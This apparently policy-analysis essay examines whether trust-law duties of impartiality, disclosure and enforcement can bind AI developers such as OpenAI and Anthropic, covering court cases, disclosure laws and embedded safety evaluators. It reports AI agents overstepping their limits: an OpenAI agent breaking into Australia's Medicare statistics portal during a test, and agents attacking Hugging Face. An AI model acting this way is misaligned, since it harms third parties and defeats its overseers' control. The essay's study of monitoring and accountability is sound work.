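A High Court judge disagreed, saying that "the trustees are entitled to be partial", and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. It held that the duty of impartiality requires trustees only to use a power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. Trustees decide how much weight each relevant fact deserves. In this case, they could consider that pensioners already had protection from inflation, and that employers in a recession had to consent to the changes.

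The ruling lets trustees consider need but does not require them to put it first. Nicholson lost even though he probably needed help more than colleagues who kept their jobs.

Trustees have the most freedom under a discretionary trust, in which the settlor names a group and lets the trustees decide who receives what. In *McPhail v Doulton* (1970), about a fund for a company's staff and their families, Lord Wilberforce called equal division "surely the last thing the settlor ever intended", because small payments to everyone might help nobody. Under a New Hampshire statute, a trustee may even give everything to one member of the group if the trust's terms set no standard. If the family trust were discretionary, the sister could pay for one child's cancer treatment and give the other nothing that year.

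### When a preference becomes a breach

A trustee cannot favour the needier beneficiary if the terms of the trust rule it out. If a will requires equal shares, the trustee must divide the capital equally even if one child is rich and the other is homeless.

A trustee also may not neglect any beneficiary. In *McNeil v. Bennett*, a Delaware case from 2001, trustees had ignored the interests of one beneficiary, Henry McNeil, for nine years. The judge awarded him and his children a make-up payment, charged the trustees a fifth of their commissions for those years, and removed one of them. A steward that set its prices without ever considering their effect on poor countries would make a similar mistake.

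A preference can also be a breach of duty because it serves the trustee's own cause. The Chancery Division's *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others* (1984) concerned a £3 billion pension fund for British miners. The five trustees appointed by the miners' union wanted the fund to stop investing abroad and to avoid industries that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry ruled that this would be a breach. The fund existed to pay pensions, so the trustees had to seek the best return for the risk and put aside their own political and moral views. He allowed a rare exception where all the beneficiaries were adults with strict shared morals, who might prefer a smaller pension to one that came from, say, alcohol.

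Charity trustees have more discretion because a charity's purpose need not be financial. The Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* sets out the principles from a 2022 English judgment. Trustees may exclude investments they reasonably think conflict with the charity's purpose, after weighing the conflict against any financial loss. But they should be careful about acting on "purely moral grounds", because supporters and beneficiaries may hold different legitimate views.

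Helping poor people is one way to benefit humanity, so an AI steward with that purpose could favour them without pursuing a private cause. A director who sent free computing to a poor country because she supported its ruling party would be acting more like the union's trustees. A company that gives poor users free access to win future customers has a mixed motive. Its directors should be able to justify the programme by what the users gain, and say what will happen to those users if they never become profitable.

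### Three moral readings of impartiality

Suppose a steward can distribute AI's benefits in three ways among a poor, a middle and a rich group of equal size. The table shows how well off a typical member of each group would end up, in units of well-being.

| Plan | Poor | Middle | Rich | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 60 | 72 | 12.3 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 42 | 60 | 12.4 |
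| C | 8 | 9 | 15 | 32 | 9.7 |

Under one reading, a unit of well-being counts the same whoever receives it, so the steward should choose A, which has the highest total. A steward handing out money would still often favour the poor, because the units measure well-being and not money. An extra $100 usually does far more for someone who earns $1,000 a year than for someone who earns $60,000.

Derek Parfit described a different reading, the priority view, in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a poor person's claim depends on how badly off she is, whether or not anyone else is richer. Someone who holds the priority view therefore sees no gain in making the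 rich worse off if nobody else benefits, whereas someone who values equality for its own sake might see some gain.

Adding up square roots is a simple way to give priority to the worse off, and it favours B. The result depends heavily on how much priority the steward gives. Under the square-root rule, a small benefit counts about 1.4 times as much for someone half as well off. At 1.3 times, A would win. B would still win at four times, but C would win at eight.

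The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. He argued that, once basic liberties and fair opportunities were secure, they would accept inequalities only if these helped the worst-off group as much as possible. Of the three plans, this principle favours C. But while C gives the poor 2 more units than B does, it gives the middle group 3 fewer and the rich 27 fewer.

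The economist John Harsanyi thought that people in the position Rawls describes would instead want the highest average, if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The average is 24 units under A and about 10.7 under C. Rawls replied that they would not know the chances, and would not gamble with their whole lives. This reply is more persuasive if 6 units is too little for a decent life than if the poor are comfortable under both B and C.

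A steward who cites Rawls to support C also goes further than Rawls did. Rawls designed his principle for the main institutions of a single society, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he declined to apply it to the whole world.

### Prices and diseases

Suppose an AI tutor costs $240 a year everywhere. That is 0.4% of a $60,000 income but 24% of a $1,000 income. If each extra user costs the company $20 a year, it could charge $30 in poor countries and still cover that cost. Customers elsewhere would pay no more than before, so the lower price is better under all three readings, provided the company can stop people in rich countries from buying at that price.

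The choice is harder when computing power runs short and a user who pays a reduced price displaces a customer who pays full price. Selling to the highest bidder does not give equal weight to equal benefits. A banker might pay $500 for an answer that saves him an hour, while a mother might have only $5 to spend on advice that could save her child. Even a steward who cared only about the total benefit should sometimes serve her first. But the company needs some customers like the banker, because their payments can fund cheap access for others.

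In medicine, the steward also has to decide what "worst-off" means. Suppose it can fund one of two research projects. One would give 2 million people aged 80 another three healthy years each, a total of 6 million years. The other would save 100,000 children who would otherwise die at five and give each fifty more years, a total of 5 million. Counting every year equally favours the older patients. If the steward applies the square-root rule to the length of each person's life, it should save the children, because they have lived far fewer years. But if it measures disadvantage by income, the answer might depend on where the patients live.

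### The OpenAI Foundation's spending

The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the total. Most of its wealth is stock in one private company, and it could not quickly sell that stock at the same valuation, but it could clearly afford to give more.

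The Foundation promised in October 2025 to spend $25 billion but set no deadline. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. The money is for health research and for reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists Alzheimer's disease, public health data and diseases with high death rates among the health priorities.

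These priorities do not commit the Foundation to any of the three readings. Alzheimer's patients are badly off by almost any measure of health, and many live in poorer countries. But patients in rich countries usually get new drugs first, so whether the research helps the worst-off will depend partly on prices and patents, which the Foundation could address in its grant terms.

The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are easier to assess. In October it announced that it will give $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C. (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). Some help people find housing or claim disability benefits, and others support the arts or local journalism. The grants are hard to defend as a way of reaching the world's poorest people, though the case for favouring compatriots might support them. They are also only a twentieth of the year's promised spending.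 In September the Foundation published plans for AI forecasts for smallholder farmers and for voice-operated tools, which could help people who cannot read.

A court applying *Edge* would ask whether the board had considered the people it left out, not whether this mixture was fair. Grants are also only part of what OpenAI does for the poor. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that an equally important question was whether the company's product was serving humanity. A lower price for ChatGPT in poor countries might help more people than any of these grants.

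### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any profits so large that a company could earn them only by transforming the economy, for example more than 1% of the world's output.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company has promised to distribute 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If it made $3.6 trillion in a year, it would owe $480 billion. Dividing this equally among eight billion people would give each person $60. Dividing it among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would give each of them $600, more than half a year's income. The second plan would probably be better under all three readings, because $60 does so little for most people who are not poor.

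The promise is also easier to make before the profits arrive. A company that thinks it has a 1% chance of such profits can make it at an expected cost of about $4.8 billion, whereas one that has already earned them would have to give up $480 billion. Companies that do not yet know who will win are a little like Rawls's imagined people. But the promise would give the poor nothing if the profits never came, and even if they did, it would not help someone who lost her job to AI years earlier.

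### Choosing without a mandate

Nobody elected the directors of OpenAI or the trustees of Anthropic to choose a theory of justice for the world. People disagree about how much priority the poor should have, and voters can at least remove a government that redistributes income. *Cowan* and the English charity principles give this objection some support, since they warn trustees against imposing their own morals on people who may not share them.

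The usual reply is that giving everyone's benefits equal weight is also a moral choice. A steward that chose A over B to stay neutral would leave the poor group with 2 units instead of 6, and would need to justify that to them. Selling to whoever pays most is no more neutral, because it gives richer people more influence.

The reply shows that a steward must choose, but not that it may choose whatever it likes. B has an advantage when a steward is unsure which reading is right, because it ranks first under the square-root rule and second under the other two readings, whereas A is worst for the poor and C has by far the lowest total. Moderate priority for the worst-off is therefore easier to defend than strict priority, which would require the steward to accept enormous losses to others for a tiny gain to the poorest.

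OpenAI's Charter lends this some support. It places the sentence about a fiduciary duty under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", alongside a promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Plan A fits that heading poorly, particularly if the rich group could use its advantage to control the others.

A steward could settle much of this by writing the weights into its terms. For example, a benefit could count twice as much for someone half as well off, which would favour B. If an attorney general or a court had to approve the weights before anyone knew which groups a particular model would help, directors would find it harder to change them later to suit their own cause.

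## The duty to inform and account when disclosure is dangerous

A steward could promise in its terms to weigh people's interests fairly and then break that promise, and outsiders could not object unless they found out. Trust law guards against this by making trustees tell beneficiaries what they are doing. But an AI steward has an unusual reason to say less, because some of what it knows could help a criminal attack a hospital.

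### What a beneficiary can demand

Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a trustee refuse an unreasonable request for information, but requires her to volunteer the material facts that beneficiaries need to protect their interests. Sometimes she must disclose those facts before she acts. In *Allard v. Pacific National Bank* (1983), a bank sold a trust's only asset, a piece of downtown Seattle land, without telling the beneficiaries. Washington's Supreme Court held that the bank should have told them first, while they could still object or look for a better offer.

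English judges have changed their view of why beneficiaries may see a trust's documents. In *O'Rourke v Darbishire* (1920), Lord Wrenbury reasoned that the documents in a sense belonged to the beneficiaries. On that view, humanity would have no right to see OpenAI's documents, because humanity doesn't own them.

In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the settlor's daughter thought the trustees had given her too little money and asked for the minutes of their meetings. The Court of Appeal held that trustees need not reveal why they used a discretion as they did, partly because disclosure could cause family quarrels and make people unwilling to serve. AI companies similarly worry that engineers will stop writing down their doubts if outsiders can read them. But this exception to the duty to inform covers only deliberations. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed,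 and *Not For Private Gain* notes that the public lacks details of when and why. Under *Londonderry*, the committee could keep its discussion private, but it would have a weaker case for withholding facts such as the dates or test results.

In *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), the Privy Council gave disclosure a new basis in the court's power to supervise trusts. Vadim Schmidt wanted information about Isle of Man trusts that his late father had helped to set up. The trustee objected that Schmidt owned nothing in the trusts because he was only someone it might choose to benefit. The Privy Council held that he could still ask a court for disclosure. Nobody has an automatic right to every document. A judge weighs the competing interests, and can order disclosure of part of a document or restrict what the recipient does with it.

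Letting a judge decide what to disclose suits AI much better than basing disclosure on ownership, because the judge can order some disclosure without ordering all of it. *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) limits how much a trustee can withhold. The Court of Appeal enforced a clause that excused trustees even from gross negligence, but Lord Justice Millett said that a trust must keep a core of duties that beneficiaries can enforce. If a steward told nobody anything, nobody could enforce its duties. When information is too dangerous to share with the public, the steward must therefore share it with someone who has the power to act on it.

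For the OpenAI Foundation, that person is California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued both the Foundation and the company in November 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" from his investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegation.

### Which facts are dangerous

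In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He also warned that a general idea can be dangerous without the details, and that drawing attention to a known danger can show attackers where to look.

AI developers hold at least four kinds of information that outsiders might want, and the hazard argument applies to them very unevenly.

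- **Hazardous technical detail** includes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy), instructions for breaking into a particular system, and ways round a model's safeguards. The case for secrecy is strong here. Even so, the owner of a vulnerable system needs the detail in order to repair it.
- **The existence and size of a risk** is much less useful to an attacker, who gains almost nothing from learning that a board puts the chance of losing control of a model at 1 in 1,000. There are exceptions. News that a model has found a flaw in one brand of hospital software would tell attackers which brand to study, and news of a new capability tells rivals that it is possible.
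- **Incidents** are usually dangerous to publish only until someone has closed the hole. The organisation that was attacked needs to know before then.
- **Conflicts of interest** give an attacker nothing. Anthropic listed its directors' shareholdings in its prospectus without endangering anyone, whereas the public learned from a lawsuit about Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, has found a way to separate the first two kinds. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. In a trial that began in 2025, it also announces each report within about a week of making it, naming the maker and the product but not explaining how the flaw works.

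Companies also keep secrets to protect their methods from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A trustee could withhold an account from beneficiaries if a leak would damage the trust, but not merely to protect her own profits. Similarly, a steward should have to show that a rival's gain would harm humanity and not only the steward's own sales.

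### Telling someone other than the public

A steward can reveal dangerous information to an intermediary, who then tells the public as much as is safe.

| | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court sitting in private | Any evidence it orders, apart from privileged legal advice | A judgment without the dangerous details | Disclosure, and changes in what the steward does |
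| Regulator | Whatever its statute allows | Often only summaries | Reports, and sometimes access to the model |
| Auditor | Whatever the law or its contract provides | An opinion or a summary | Nothing, but it can refuse its approval |
| Embedded evaluator | The internal systems that the company opens to it | Its findings, after redactions | Nothing, but it can complain publicly or leave |

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot refuse or choose its examiners, and they can demand its records, but American rules keep most of their findings confidential. An embedded evaluator may be able to tell the public far more, but it sees only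 what the company agrees to show.

No party in the table is ideal alone, but an evaluator could study the model and publish the findings while a regulator made sure the company gave the evaluator access.

### Four laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information. The three state laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July and that audits are due to begin in 2028.

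| | In force | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Critical incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | Critical incidents within 72 hours |
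| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028, for audits | Summaries of the audits | An independent check of the developer's compliance |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with the main enforcement powers a year later | A summary of the data used in training | Serious incidents "without undue delay", and technical documents on request |

California's law sensibly lets a developer cut material from what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires it to describe what kind of material it cut and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state regular, non-public summaries of any catastrophic risk from using models internally.

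The law is weaker on incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into a company and copy its files without triggering a report. The law also doesn't require independent audits. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for audits and shutdown controls.

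The European law gives officials the most power, because the Commission can demand documents and test a model itself if the documents are not enough. Illinois will give the public an outside auditor's view of whether a developer complied, but the developer will hire the auditor, just as companies hire their financial auditors.

Humanity learns little about conflicts of interest through any of these laws. They concentrate on models, so a director's shares in a supplier become public mainly through securities filings, journalism and lawsuits.

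### The promises of September 2026

Amodei and Altman had both promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The White House agreement later that month included a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already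 ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly.

Anthropic's second choice was stronger. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

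Those terms may have taken some bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic does keep the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before.

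OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms for each.

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.
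- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

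This work is useful, but the evaluators have much less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not already approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a beneficiary would most want to know. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. So far, Anthropic has substantially kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has made a start.

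Even a good evaluator has to consider whether the company will invite it back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack, but spent six over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the way they wrote and redacted the report was influenced by the danger of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. They also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers.

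*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is a reasonable request for a flaw that an attacker could use, but it would be a poor reason to delay a finding that the company had skipped a test.

### An intrusion into Medicare

During an internal test early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

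The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, which it found while searching billions of old training and test runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later that month. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

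Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

A trustee would probably not have had to speak on 19 June, because nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew then. But a trustee may be at fault for failing to watch, and better monitoring was evidently possible. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that by October OpenAI was checking training runs in real time and had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

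The duty arose by 12 August at the latest. A prudent trustee verifies facts but can warn people while doing so. OpenAI could have written that its agent appeared to have entered the portal in June, described the route, and promised further details as it learned them. Services Australia shut the portal down less than six days after the email. At that speed, it would have responded to a warning on 12 August by closing the portal by 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Until the portal closed, anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it, so the danger of helping attackers was a reason to speak sooner in this case.

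She would have had to tell several people, though not all on the same day.

- **Services Australia** needed the technical details at once, by telephone as well as email. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber defence agency, needed them too, in case the agent had entered other systems.
- **OpenAI's safety committee** needed to know the same day, because it can halt work on a model.
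- **The attorneys general of California and Delaware** needed a report within days, because they enforce the Foundation's mission.
- **The public** could safely have learned of the intrusion once the portal was offline, even if the exact method stayed secret.

Strictly, Services Australia was a victim, not a beneficiary, so a private trustee's duty to inform might not have covered it. A steward that says it serves all of humanity cannot easily rely on that distinction, because its beneficiaries include Australians.

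The date of public disclosure should also not depend on the victim's permission. On 18 September Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The agency may have had good reasons, such as checking its other systems, but it also had an embarrassing flaw to explain. A fixed deadline, extended only while a danger still exists, would prevent the company and its victim from jointly keeping an incident quiet.

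None of the four laws would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia. Incident reports under these laws go to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and California's definition of an incident probably excludes a break-in that injured nobody. If California's law had applied, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 27 August. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

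A deadline that runs from discovery also favours companies that never search their records, because they have nothing to report. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search and had notified over 100 organisations. A careless rival that spent nothing would appear to have had fewer intrusions. To avoid rewarding carelessness, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, and it would have to count the deadline from when adequate monitoring would have caught the intrusion.

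## Whether the duties can be enforced against a powerful steward

Someone who discovers a breach still needs a court that will hear the case and can enforce its order. The widow in the family trust has one. If she proves that her sister-in-law wrongly bought the house, and the sister-in-law refuses to sign it back, the judge can transfer the title without her signature. A judge could appoint a receiver to run an AI company, but the receiver would need the company's engineers even to find every copy of a model.

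### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What the court orders | How it could fail against an AI steward |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stop a planned act, or perform a duty | Outsiders learn of the plan too late |
| Compensation | Pay for the loss | The loss is more than the steward owns |
| Surrender of profits | Hand over the gain | The steward gained influence, which a court cannot easily measure |
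| Removal | Replace the people in charge | Staff and investors follow the people who left |

All four require a claimant with standing, which is the legal right to bring the case. The claimant must also know about the breach and sue before a deadline.

Compensation is least useful against the worst harms. If a disaster cost outsiders $50 trillion, a company worth $1.1 trillion could pay them about 2% of that. An injunction is much better suited to irreversible harm, but it works only if the steward obeys. Courts punish disobedience as contempt, but a company worth hundreds of billions might simply pay a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Its directors would find the threat of prison harder to ignore.

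### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk asked for nearly every remedy in the table. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to surrender up to $180 billion in gains, and that he also wanted Altman and Brockman dismissed. Before the trial he asked for an injunction, arguing that OpenAI might never get the approval it needed from the attorneys general. The judge refused, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

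Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, with an advisory jury, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), which made the remedies phase unnecessary for those claims.

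Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He argued that he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The cut-off dates for the two claims were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported, and the jurors thought any harm to Musk came before those dates.

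The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so the case did not settle whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached one. Brockman, one of the defendants, revealed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

Musk promised to appeal, but he could not do so immediately because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal early. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, reviewed the case some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted this and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. A mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute. Musk's company xAI did file an appeal in July, but in a separate case about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing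 dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The time limit for claims like Musk's against OpenAI usually starts when the claimant knew or should have known of the breach, so keeping a breach secret would not normally protect whoever committed it. Musk lost because the jurors thought OpenAI's changes were visible enough to start the time limit. He overstated the ruling's effect when he called it a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years", in a post that AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes.

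His defeat does show a different weakness. Few people can sue a charity, so if one of them waits too long, there may be nobody else who can bring the case. Deadlines of two or three years also suit disputes over money better than disputes over safety decisions, whose consequences may take longer to appear.

### What attorneys general can do

Attorneys general do not need to prove standing, and they may have much longer to sue. California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust. He could therefore, in principle, challenge OpenAI's transfers to its 2019 subsidiary until about 2029, although his agreement not to oppose the later restructuring would make that awkward. He can also demand documents, oppose a transaction before it happens, and ask a court to remove directors.

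California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used several of these powers. By January 2025 he was asking OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he opened a formal investigation. By early October 2026 he had also served a subpoena about other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November.

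Delaware was slower to act. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that the state had served its own subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman in September with questions about the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Senators can compel testimony and publish what they learn, but they cannot order OpenAI to pay anyone or dismiss a director.

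Other states are relying on consumer law. Alabama issued its subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate group of 42 attorneys general is investigating user safety, data practices and the protection of children. Florida has already sued, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (ABA Journal, *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*). Most of these cases could have gone ahead even if OpenAI had no stated mission to benefit humanity. They are evidence that states will enforce ordinary law against an AI developer, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone will enforce its mission.

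Attorneys general also have few people to do this work. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states that answered. Very few charity lawyers can judge whether a company isolated its agents properly, so an attorney general also needs money to hire technical experts.

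Elections can push an attorney general toward or away from enforcement, because suing an unpopular company can win votes and so can protecting a large local employer. Baker's report appeared the day before voters in California and Delaware chose an attorney general, though nothing suggests that this influenced the investigation. Federal politics matters too, because another federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI might succeed. Bonta's department says he has already opposed three.

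Investigators depend on the company for information, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. They can subpoena a test report only if they suspect it exists. If Bonta's allegation that OpenAI withheld incidents is right, the company's most important outside supervisor has been working from an incomplete record.

Even when attorneys general know enough to object, they cannot compel a company to act without a court order. This limit applied when fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI halt its internal cybersecurity evaluations, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

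### Trustees that control the law

The best evidence of what happens when a trustee is more powerful than its beneficiaries comes from governments that have held property for people who could not vote them out. Two such cases ended very differently.

Banaba, a small Pacific island then under British rule, was rich in phosphate. In 1900 a British company obtained the right to mine it for 999 years at £50 a year. The governments of Britain, Australia and New Zealand later took over the mining and supplied cheap fertiliser to Australian and New Zealand farmers. A British official fixed the royalties the islanders received for some of their land. The islanders sued, arguing that the Crown had been their trustee and had let them receive too little.

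*Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977) took more than 200 days in court. Sir Robert Megarry ruled that the Crown's duty was a "trust in the higher sense", meaning a duty of government that courts do not enforce, even when official documents use the word "trust". He had no power to put the wrong right and could only draw the government's attention to it. The three governments then offered the islanders A$10 million, without accepting that they owed it.

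The American case began with an 1887 law that divided tribal land into individual plots. The government held many of the plots in trust and collected the rent from farmers, loggers and oil companies. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996 because the government could not tell the owners how much it had collected or where the money had gone.

The courts ruled in *Cobell v. Norton* (2001) and earlier decisions that the government had broken its duty to account, but they had trouble making it comply. In 1999 the judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents. The Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of potentially relevant records, and its lawyers took more than three months to tell the judge. In 2006 an appeals court assigned the case to a new judge at the government's request.

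The government agreed to settle in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, who had claimed $47 billion, and most of the rest was to buy small shares of land from willing owners. Appeals against the settlement lasted until 2012, sixteen years after the case began and a year after Cobell died.

The American claimants did better largely because a 1994 act of Congress required the government to account for the money, and an older law let people seek court orders against federal agencies. The islanders had only the general idea that the Crown was their trustee. A government that claims to hold AI in trust would therefore need to write specific duties into a statute and allow people to sue over them, though a legislature could still repeal the statute.

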